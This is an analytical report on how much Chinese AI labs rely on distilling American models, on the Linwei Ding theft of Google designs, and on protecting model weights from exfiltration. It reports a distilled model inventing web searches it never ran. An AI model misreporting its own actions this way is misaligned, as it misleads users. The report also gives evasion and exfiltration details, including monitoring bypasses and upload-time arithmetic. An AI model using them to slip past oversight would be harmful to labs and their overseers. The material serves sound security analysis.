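Blocking distillation slows a Chinese lab only to the extent that the lab depends on it, and well-placed people disagree widely about how much Chinese labs do. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two unnamed people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

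### What 300 Chinese documents show

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. The documents describe researchers using American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems. They also describe companies writing software to automate the process, and specialists preparing the results to train smaller Chinese models. Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry.

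In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training small Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o plan how to divide a programming problem among several agents, and trained a smaller model to make such plans. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can train on it as often as it likes.

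The documents are good evidence that distillation is common, since researchers had little reason to invent it, but poor evidence of how much it adds to a leading model. GPT-4o was almost two years old when the Meituan paper appeared, and the student models were small. The team that builds Kimi is unlikely to publish a paper about training it on Claude. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* has the same limitation, but it also reports that some Chinese researchers, many of them tied to the army or the defence industry, have published ways to avoid detection.

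Reuters also found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. But the government documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models, and a factory that trains a small model on DeepSeek's answers is also following the policy.

### The Shanghai experiment

One of the Reuters examples is detailed enough to show what a distiller gets. For *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers in which one of OpenAI's o1 reasoning models reconsidered its own steps. They used GPT-4o mini to translate the answers, which gave them 10,750 examples in English and Chinese, all about mathematics. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on these examples and tested it on other subjects.

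| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions, first set | 81.6% | 88.0% |
| Open-ended questions, second set | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| Resisting misleading questions | 89.7% | 92.7% |
| Short factual questions, English | 10.6% | 10.4% |
| Short factual questions, Chinese | 47.1% | 45.8% |
| General factual questions, Chinese | 69.1% | 62.7% |
| Safety, average of three sets | 94.3% | 93.0% |

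Qwen learned to write fuller and better organised answers but gained no factual knowledge. Its answers sometimes described web searches it had not run, with made-up results. The gains on open-ended questions are based on three experts' scores on only 50 questions per set, and the experts may prefer long, tidy answers.

"Surpassing O1-preview" in the paper's subtitle refers to a separate mathematics model that the team trained on tens of thousands of examples. It solved 13 of 30 problems from the AIME, an American competition, and o1-preview solved 12. A difference of one problem could easily be luck. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the teacher was a different model, o1-mini. That model solved 21 of the problems. Huang and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a score for their own model before distillation, so it may already have been able to solve some of the 13.

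### The claim that distillation is the main cause

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the six accused companies' model development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence. Heavy use shows that a lab found Claude worth the trouble, but not how good its models would have been without distillation.

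The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, found in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies know why they adopted Chinese models but probably not how Chinese labs trained them. The committees also received classified briefings and consulted American AI developers, so they may have better evidence than the public does.

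Anthropic made a more modest claim in February, that the Chinese labs' rapid advances depended in significant part on American models. Anthropic has an interest in this view beyond competition, because it supports limits on chip exports to China. Good Chinese models look like evidence that those limits have failed, unless the labs got their abilities from American models.

### The view that it is one cause among several

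Nathan Lambert, who helped build the American open model Olmo 3, replied to Anthropic's February accusations in the Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. But he estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot's 16.4 million exchanges, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's later training meaningfully. By comparison, his team's fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3 contained 20 billion tokens.

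That estimate is probably too high as a measure of training data, because a coding agent resends much of the same text at every step. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens of new output, the total would be about 33 billion tokens, still more than the Olmo 3 set.

Lambert nevertheless doubts that distillation was crucial. Using another model's answers to train a lab's own model is a research problem, he writes, and researchers have often seen it make the model being trained, the student, worse. Reinforcement learning also has to use the student's own attempts. If Kimi keeps making the same mistake in a certain kind of proof, that mistake has to be identified in Kimi's own attempts during training, and a correct proof by Claude doesn't contain it. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, and the lab has to supply it.

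In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that losing access to American models would not greatly hamper Chinese labs. He is a researcher at Zyphra, an American lab that also distils from other models. Distilled answers mostly give the student model a start, and he thinks the big gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. A lab that couldn't distil could have its model attempt each problem many times, then train it on the correct answers. It could also pay Chinese experts to write solutions, much as American labs pay experts through companies such as Scale and Mercor. Labs prefer to distil because it is far cheaper and less trouble.

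Beren says the hard parts of reinforcement learning are building varied tasks that a model cannot cheat at and scoring the attempts reliably. But Anthropic alleges that Chinese labs had Claude do both, writing tasks and grading answers. His argument is therefore persuasive about reasoning traces but less so about everything else a lab can get from Claude.

Kyle Chan, who testified to Congress in April 2026, said the distillation campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. He pointed to published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine.

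### Did the gap narrow when the campaigns took place?

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, published a report in October 2026 that helps to test the strong claim. Its online companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, says that Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges to four Chinese companies. This figure is the sum of Anthropic's February and June totals, so it adds no independent evidence, and it leaves out the much larger totals Anthropic published in September.

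The more useful part is a chart of the best American and Chinese scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. SCSP read the values off the chart by eye.

| Date | American lead, in points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | about 26 |
| January 2025 | about 3 |
| November 2025 | about 9 |
| July 2026, Fable 5 against Kimi K3 | 5 |

Most of the narrowing in the American lead came before February 2025. The American agencies date DeepSeek's distillation campaign from at least late 2024, Moonshot's from mid-2025 and most of the others from late 2025. The American lead grew during 2025, as more labs allegedly began to distil.

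This suggests the known campaigns weren't the main cause, but it doesn't rule out a larger role for distillation overall. OpenAI barely enforced its ban on China until July 2024, and nobody has published a count of what Chinese labs collected before then. Data from late 2025 would also have affected models released in 2026, when the lead shrank again. SCSP itself warns that convergence doesn't establish causation, and it credits Chinese labs with real engineering gains.

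The claim fits some releases better than others. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3. At least eight of these, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1 did in January 2025, so they can't have helped train the original R1. The agencies may mean the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later that year. But they also say that this distillation took place by mid-2025, before GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 came out, so either the list or the dates must be wrong.

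DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. By then, Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek only the 150,000 exchanges that Lambert dismissed, and the 12.1 million came in July. The timing fits distillation much better as an explanation for Zhipu's progress. Zhipu allegedly had American models solve and grade hacking challenges shortly before it released GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking.

### Do the labs with the most traffic have the best models?

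In February, Anthropic attributed almost four times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to Moonshot, and far fewer to DeepSeek than to either. But MiniMax's models do not appear among the leading open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and then K2.6 held the lead, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 overtook them in June, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

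Over the summer, Alibaba allegedly sent more than six times as much traffic as Moonshot. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max-Preview three days after Moonshot's Kimi K3 and claimed that its model trailed only Fable 5. If Alibaba's assessment of its own model is right, the lab that sent more traffic was slightly ahead.

Three labs are too few to settle the question, because their rankings by traffic and by quality would match perfectly by chance one time in six. The counts also cover different periods and include only Claude traffic. A weak lab may distil more because it is behind, which would hide a real benefit from distillation.

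ByteDance reportedly forbids distillation, and neither Anthropic nor the agencies accuse it. It would make a better comparison if outsiders could check its practices. Zhang Chi says it too has a model close to the frontier on paper. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distil*, a writer who visited most of the leading labs objects to treating what three companies did as the method of a whole country. Anthropic's list has since grown to seven, but the objection still applies to labs that nobody has accused.

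When K3 appeared in July, Dario Amodei had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for another six months, according to Fortune (2026). His company had by then spent months studying Chinese traffic to Claude. Either it had missed a lot of that traffic, or the traffic was a poor guide to how good the next model would be.

### What the labs' own reports describe

DeepSeek's R1 paper contains the result that copying explains least well. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to the pretrained V3 base model without first training it on worked examples from any model. This version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME problems. It had flaws, such as mixing languages, and DeepSeek used some worked examples to train the finished R1. But R1-Zero showed that a lab can produce strong reasoning without a teacher model's reasoning traces.

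Answers from American models may still have reached R1-Zero through V3's pretraining data. In the later version of the paper published in *Nature*, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately included OpenAI's outputs, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Any lab that trains on recent web pages has this problem, including American labs.

Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes an improved optimiser, the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. The optimiser kept training stable for a model with a trillion weights over 15.5 trillion tokens. Zhipu's 2025 report on GLM-4.5 describes training separate models for reasoning, agentic work and conversation, then distilling all three into one. A lab could ask Claude for advice about such problems, but it would not solve them by training on Claude's answers to coding questions.

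These reports are credible about what the labs built, since other developers can download the models and try many of the methods. They are much weaker evidence that the labs didn't use data collected in breach of a rival's terms, because a company would have good reason not to mention it. The reports also predate the campaigns of summer 2026.

The evidence suggests that distillation is probably not the main reason Chinese labs got close to the frontier. It probably explains a much larger share of their recent gains in particular skills, especially agentic coding and hacking, where the alleged campaigns were largest or best timed. Moonshot could measure this directly by training the same model with and without Claude's answers, but nobody outside the company can.

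### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

Much of the belief that Chinese labs had found a radically cheaper way to build AI came from the $5.576 million training cost that DeepSeek gave in its technical report on V3, published in December 2024. DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying the hours its Nvidia H800 chips ran by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
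| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, data and the price of the chips. The figure is for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. Many people took it for the cost of R1, and CyberScoop describes it as the cost of R1's final training run. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra computing for R1 at $294,000.

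The American agencies call the figure misleading because it omits "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". It does omit that cost, but the cost may have been small. GPT-4o's output cost $10 per million tokens in late 2024, so a billion tokens would have cost $10,000. Even 100 billion tokens, five times the Olmo 3 set, would have cost $1 million and raised the total by 18%. The figure also leaves out years of salaries and failed experiments, which probably cost much more.

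The agencies may instead mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself. That could be far more, since DeepSeek might have had to pay experts or develop a stronger model first. But that amount would measure how much DeepSeek saved, and the agencies don't estimate it.

### Can a student overtake its teacher?

Huang and colleagues warn that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher. That is right for a student that only imitates, but a lab can be choosier. Suppose the teacher solves 60% of a set of coding problems on a single attempt, and the lab asks for four attempts at each and keeps only code that passes the tests. If every attempt has an independent 60% chance of success, the lab ends up with a correct solution to 97% of the problems:

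$$1 - 0.4^4 = 0.974$$

The student then learns from a better set of answers than the teacher usually gives. In practice the figure would be lower, because a model tends to fail repeatedly at the same hard problems. The method also needs a reliable way to check each answer. The lab can then go beyond the teacher with reinforcement learning, or combine teachers with different strengths.

Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one time better than the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. He thinks a Chinese model could pass the American frontier in the same way, though he considers it unlikely.

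A Chinese model may already have surpassed an American model it was distilled from in front-end coding, which produces the part of a program that users see. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers in blind tests run by the evaluation company Arena preferred Kimi K3 to Fable 5 and every other leading American model for this work. If Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers, K3 did better at this than the model it learned from. Otherwise, the result is evidence of Moonshot's own skill. In either case, preferences between web pages partly reflect taste. Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote in April that foreign copies did not match the full capabilities of the American originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

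### What distillation means for limits on chips

American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones. The United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI capacity, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes China's computing deficit as large and growing because of export controls. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, since the provider's chips process the lab's questions, and getting around an API ban is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

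The amount of chip time that a lab borrows this way is smaller than one might expect. A model needs roughly two calculations per active weight for every token it reads or writes, and six per token in training. (The active weights are those the model uses for a given token, 37 billion of 671 billion in V3.) Suppose Claude has 100 billion active weights, a figure Anthropic does not publish, and each of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges came to 12,000 tokens. The total is 1.8 trillion tokens. The work of handling them, compared with that of pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, is

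$$\frac{2 \times (100 \times 10^9) \times (1.8 \times 10^{12})}{6 \times (37 \times 10^9) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12})} \approx 0.11$$

The largest campaign Anthropic has reported would have used about a ninth of the computing that DeepSeek needed to pretrain a model in 2024. Distillation saves more on experiments. An American lab may try 20 ways of teaching a model to repair software before one works, and a distiller avoids the 19 failures. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that labs with little computing power are unlikely to find new methods faster than labs with a lot. But they can copy methods after others have found them, and both distillation and published papers help them do so.

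Distillation therefore weakens chip limits without making them pointless, because a lab still needs its own chips for pretraining and reinforcement learning. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* treats measures against distillation as a way to get the full effect from export controls. Lambert thinks that fully blocking distillation is almost impossible and that restricting chip sales would do much more.

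A lab also needs chips to serve its customers, however it trained its model. Holding one copy of Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights in memory takes 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and serving millions of people takes many copies. Distilling a narrow skill into a small model reduces the number of chips needed. A model with 7 billion weights fits easily on one such chip and suits a factory that needs help with a single task, but it could not replace K3.

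## Theft of trade secrets and model weights

Getting a rival's model weights or the designs of its computing systems usually requires theft, because distillation provides neither. In the best documented case of AI theft with a Chinese connection, a Google employee took designs for the data centres where the company trains its models. Because the case went through a full trial in an American court, far more of the evidence is public than for any distillation campaign.

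### What Linwei Ding took from Google

In 2019, Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer living in California, to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. In March 2024, prosecutors charged him with copying more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. During the same period he was secretly dealing with two Chinese companies. Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, offered him the job of chief technology officer, and he founded the other, Zhisuan.

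By the trial, the count had grown to 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. Those documents came to 2,425 pages, about a sixth of the total, The Wire China reported.

The trade secrets described Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, its systems built from graphics chips, and a custom network card, but did not include an AI model. They also covered the software that lets the chips communicate and makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A large model does not fit on one chip, so this software has to divide the calculation among thousands. If it does this badly, expensive chips sit idle until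 others finish.

In November 2023 Ding presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. A company document said the company had experience with Google's platform of 10,000 chips and only needed to "replicate and upgrade it".

### How Google found out

Google missed several chances to stop Ding. He copied the material into his own notes before uploading it, which removed the author names and folder labels that Google's monitoring software looked for. While he was in China, an intern swiped his badge at a Google office so that he seemed to be at work. Google did not notice that his laptop was using a network address in China.

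In early December 2023, Google's security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files. An investigator called him, and Ding said he had no other job. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. Ding then downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December.

A few days later, someone outside the company told Google about his presentation in Beijing. Google suspended his access, found the uploads and went to the FBI, which searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly back to Beijing. Google's own systems had caught only the 66 files, so The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* overstates the company's role in crediting it with detecting the theft.

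Part of Google's difficulty was that its software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day from company devices. If it had flagged only one in 10,000 as suspicious, investigators would have had 600 cases to check every day, nearly all of them innocent.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

In February 2025, prosecutors expanded the charges against Ding to seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Both crimes involve taking a secret, but economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on all 14 counts after deliberating for about three hours.

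On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions and let the others stand, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The main problem was that Ding had finished uploading the files by spring 2023, while the evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. That evidence included talks with a state-owned group in Shanghai and an application to a government talent programme. Prosecutors said his download that December was part of the same crime, but Chhabria answered that they had not presented it to the jury as a theft.

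Chhabria also doubted that Ding had meant to help the state. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that, in the judge's view, Ding had by late 2023 only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The distinction seems right, since a founder can seek to sell computing power to a state-owned company without acting as its agent.

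On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, although each theft count carried up to ten years. He also imposed two years of supervised release, almost $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports a $25,000 fine. Ding is appealing.

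In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus, and three entities connected with MiraclePlus, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The law behind the sanctions covers significant thefts of trade secrets whether or not a foreign state is involved. MiraclePlus had admitted Ding to its start-up programme and taken 7% of his company. At the trial, prosecutors had alleged that he deceived both MiraclePlus and Google, including by inventing a reference from a Google vice president. This allegation weakens the case that MiraclePlus knew about the theft, though the firm could have benefited from it unknowingly.

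### What the files were worth

Prosecutors argued that the files spared Ding much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer, on which Google had spent ten years and millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). His lawyers replied that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents. The defense's expert witness, Steve Novak, found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild even parts of the system from the 105 documents.

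Both sides may have been right. Even if the documents are far from a complete set of plans, a team that already builds supercomputers could save months by learning how Google connects its chips, though a team without that experience might hardly know how to use them.

Ding's attempts to sell his experience suggest that it had limited value outside Google. One Chinese company told his recruiter that Google builds most of its systems itself, so its engineers may not adapt well to other companies. Three large investors turned down the project he pitched with Rongshu, one because the technical plan lacked detail. MiraclePlus did invest, but it offers every start-up in its programme the same $300,000 for a 7% stake, so its investment is weak evidence of the files' value.

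Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the secrets to anyone or opened the notes after uploading them, and Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time employee. China's AI industry therefore probably gained little or nothing from the theft. A company such as Huawei, which designs its own AI chips and links them into large systems, could have made much better use of the files.

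### Why know-how can matter as much as a model

Suppose a Chinese lab has 10,000 chips that do useful calculations 30% of the time. If stolen designs help it raise that to 40%, it gets as much work done as it would have with 13,333 chips at the old rate. The lab has in effect gained 3,333 chips without getting any past American export controls, and it keeps the gain for every model it trains afterwards. Stealing a model would not give it a comparable lasting increase in computing capacity.

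Better training methods have a similar effect. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard fell by half about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the American research organisation RAND. A lab whose methods were eight months out of date would therefore need twice as many chips to match a lab with current ones. Over a year the difference would be a factor of

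$$2^{12/8} \approx 2.8$$

This probably overstates what a thief could gain, because many of the improvements behind that trend were published in papers, and rival labs often discover the unpublished ones themselves.

Know-how is also harder to guard than a model's weights, which are one very large file that a lab can keep on a few well-protected systems. A training method may be in code, meeting notes and chat messages, and 50 researchers may know it well enough to explain it in conversation. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered human methods such as recruiting insiders highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

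Ding's messages show how hard it can be to distinguish trade secrets from an engineer's general knowledge. When Rongshu's chairman asked whether Google's internal library was confidential, Ding answered that the documents were, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job. American law is stricter, since an engineer can misuse a trade secret that he has memorised. But a court cannot make him forget the skills he learned at work, and companies everywhere hire people for those skills.

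Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people know a whole method. But researchers who cannot discuss their work will repeat each other's mistakes. At the study's strictest levels, a lab would keep staff in isolated facilities, vet them to government standards and restrict their travel. A lab can reasonably protect its weights more strictly than its ideas, since restricting access to one file disrupts far fewer people.

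### What a thief gets with the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once, including skills that no distiller thought to ask about. They can run it and train away its refusals without the provider seeing how they use it.

A stolen model would also be excellent for distillation, because anyone who holds the weights can read the full reasoning trace and the probability of every possible next token. They could continuously distil the model into smaller ones that suit the chips they have, and Anthropic would not see any of the exchanges.

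*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a model's weights are an attractive target. Making a frontier model takes data, research and a great deal of computing. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the chips to run it. The architecture is the plan of how the weights fit together, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights themselves.

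RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, GPT-4's $78 million training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. (The study also converts the price to $0.0065 per word, which should be per thousand words.)

A thief's supply of chips limits how it can use stolen model weights. Thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold one copy of a one-terabyte model, which may be enough for a small team of researchers or hackers. Running thousands of copies to do AI research would take far more chips.

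A stolen model also loses value over time. If a Chinese lab is three months behind the best public models, stealing one saves it about three months, after which its own next model may be just as good. A stolen internal model would be worth more because customers cannot use or distil it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, which might be of lasting use to the thief.

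American companies have much less reason to steal from Chinese labs. Most of the leading Chinese models that outsiders know about have open weights, which anyone can download (multipliercg, *Securing AI from exfiltration*).

### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff from frontier labs, and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. Before then, a lab could say it took security seriously without anyone knowing what that meant. The study considered 38 distinct attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the study.

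| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A top state agency on a priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

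The levels are cut-offs on a continuous scale, so a lab just below level 4 may be nearly as safe as one just above it. They also depend on the attacker's priorities. The same Chinese agency could fail against a level 4 lab in a routine operation but succeed if its leaders decided the model was worth almost any effort.

RAND thought weights were easier to protect than most other AI secrets. Many employees need to use a model, but hardly any need to copy its weights, so a lab can have them send requests through a narrow interface that returns only answers. If Google could have protected its chip documents this way, Ding would have had little to upload, but engineers have to read designs to work on them.

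### Where the labs stand

Labs do not usually announce which of RAND's security levels they have reached. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of level 4. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that most labs could not count on stopping a determined state.

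In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard for Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 controls. Employees need a second person's approval to access the model's weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic said in its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, that the standard was meant to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. It did not promise to stop a state that targeted Anthropic specifically, or a sophisticated insider.

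In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, Google DeepMind used RAND's scale to recommend level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The recommendation was for future models, so it doesn't show how well Google protected its weights at the time.

The SL5 Task Force has been developing prototypes to make level 5, the top of the scale, practical for AI companies, according to multipliercg, who adds that labs' security teams want better protection without slowing down development. That conflict is hard to avoid, since isolating a model's weights from the internet also makes it harder to sell the model through an API.

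### How long it takes to copy a model out

A model's size helps the defender. If a model has $N$ weights stored at $b$ bytes each, and the thief copies them over $k$ connections at $r$ bytes per second each, the time needed is

$$t = \frac{N \times b}{k \times r}$$

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte. Copying it over a single connection limited to one megabyte per second takes 11.6 days.

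| Model | Size | At 1 megabyte per second | At 100 megabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights, two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 23.1 days | 5.6 hours |
| 1 trillion weights, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 2.8 hours |
| 1 trillion weights, half a byte each | 0.5 terabytes | 5.8 days | 1.4 hours |
| Kimi K3's size, one byte each | 2.8 terabytes | 32.4 days | 7.8 hours |

Ordinary file compression does not help the thief much, because weights look almost random and contain little repetition. Rounding each weight to fewer digits can halve the file, usually with some loss of quality. Developers routinely do this to make models cheaper to run. So a limit that looks safe for the original file may be too loose for a rounded copy.

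The transfer time matters mainly because it gives the lab a chance to notice. If the lab has a 10% chance each day of spotting the transfer, the thief has a 30% chance of getting the whole terabyte out over 11.6 days. Halving the file first raises that chance to 54%. At 100 megabytes per second, the thief would finish before the first day's check. If the lab stops the transfer halfway, the thief has half the weights, which are usually worth far less than half as much as the full model because almost every answer depends on all its layers.

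A single company-wide limit on outgoing data would not work, because a large provider sends out so much text. At about four bytes per token of English, a provider that produces a trillion tokens a day sends its customers about four terabytes, so a thief could hide several copies of a one-terabyte model in a week's traffic.

A limit on each server is much tighter. A server that writes 10,000 tokens a second needs to send out only about 40 kilobytes of text a second. If its uploads were capped at that rate, copying out the one-terabyte model would take 289 days. A thief who controlled 100 such servers would need only 2.9 days, but each extra server would add to the risk of getting caught. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed limits of this kind in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024).

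The limits apply only to data that leaves over the network. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, so an insider who can reach the right machine could carry it out. The limits also do not protect trade secrets. Even at 200 kilobytes a page, Ding's 14,000 pages would total a few gigabytes and pass through the one-megabyte limit in under an hour.

### Leaks and suspected thefts

No theft of a leading American lab's frontier weights is publicly known. This is only moderate evidence that none has happened, because a careful thief would try to leave no trace and a lab that discovered a theft might keep quiet.

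RAND lists one clear case, and arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model of the time leaked online and could not be recovered, citing reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's servers. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, one of whom apparently passed it on. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked the model.

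Other incidents exposed company information but not model weights. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models, The New York Times reported the following year. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published much of the source code of Claude Code. The release let rivals see how the agent manages files and tools, but it did not include the underlying model.

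Citing a single anonymous source, Albergotti reported in June that a China-linked group was suspected of having gained access to Mythos. This suspicion also concerned use of the model, not possession of its weights.

### The theft in AI 2027

The best-known forecast of China stealing model weights is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with Scott Alexander and three others in April 2025. In it, Chinese agents steal the most advanced model of a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, in February 2027.

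In the scenario, Chinese intelligence expects to get only one chance at theft, because OpenBrain will improve its security afterwards, so it waits for a model worth the risk. OpenBrain's security is at RAND's level 3, which is not meant to stop a state. With an insider's help, the thieves copy about 100 gigabytes from each of 25 servers in under two hours. An AI system that monitors the network detects the theft too late to stop it.

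A limit on how fast each server can send data out could slow the theft considerably. To move 100 gigabytes in two hours, each server has to send about 14 megabytes per second. At one megabyte per second, it would take 28 hours, long enough for someone to respond to the alarm. The scenario therefore assumes that OpenBrain either has no tight limit on each server or has one that an insider can get around.

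It also assumes that the stolen model is valuable enough to risk a serious conflict with the United States. In the scenario it is, because AI agents already do much of OpenBrain's research and a lab without them falls steadily behind. China also gathers its researchers and chips in one place, so it can use the stolen model.

Critics have mostly attacked the dates in AI 2027. A physicist who writes as titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that part of the forecast used a growth curve that predicted superhuman programmers within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. The forecasters later revised their timeline model. The criticism weakens the case for a theft in early 2027 but doesn't make theft itself less plausible, since a state could want a very good model well before the model can replace programmers.

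By early December 2026, the date in the scenario was still two months away. As in the scenario, American labs keep their strongest models to themselves, and those models speed up the labs' own research. But China has several competing companies, most of which publish their weights, instead of the scenario's single national project. These companies have also stayed close to the best public American models. Anthropic alleges that many of them did so partly by distillation, which carries much less risk than breaking into a lab. A Chinese government that can follow a few months behind at low cost has less reason to gamble on a theft. It would have more reason if defences against distillation work, or if the gap between internal and public models grows.

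### How AI hackers change the odds

RAND measured attackers by people, time and money because in 2024 a serious attack needed skilled humans. AI has since made some of that skill very cheap. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

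The network was hardened and its designers had not planted a way in, so the models did original security research to get through. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. As recently as April, the institute's best result had been Claude Mythos Preview's success against a much smaller, weakly defended network.

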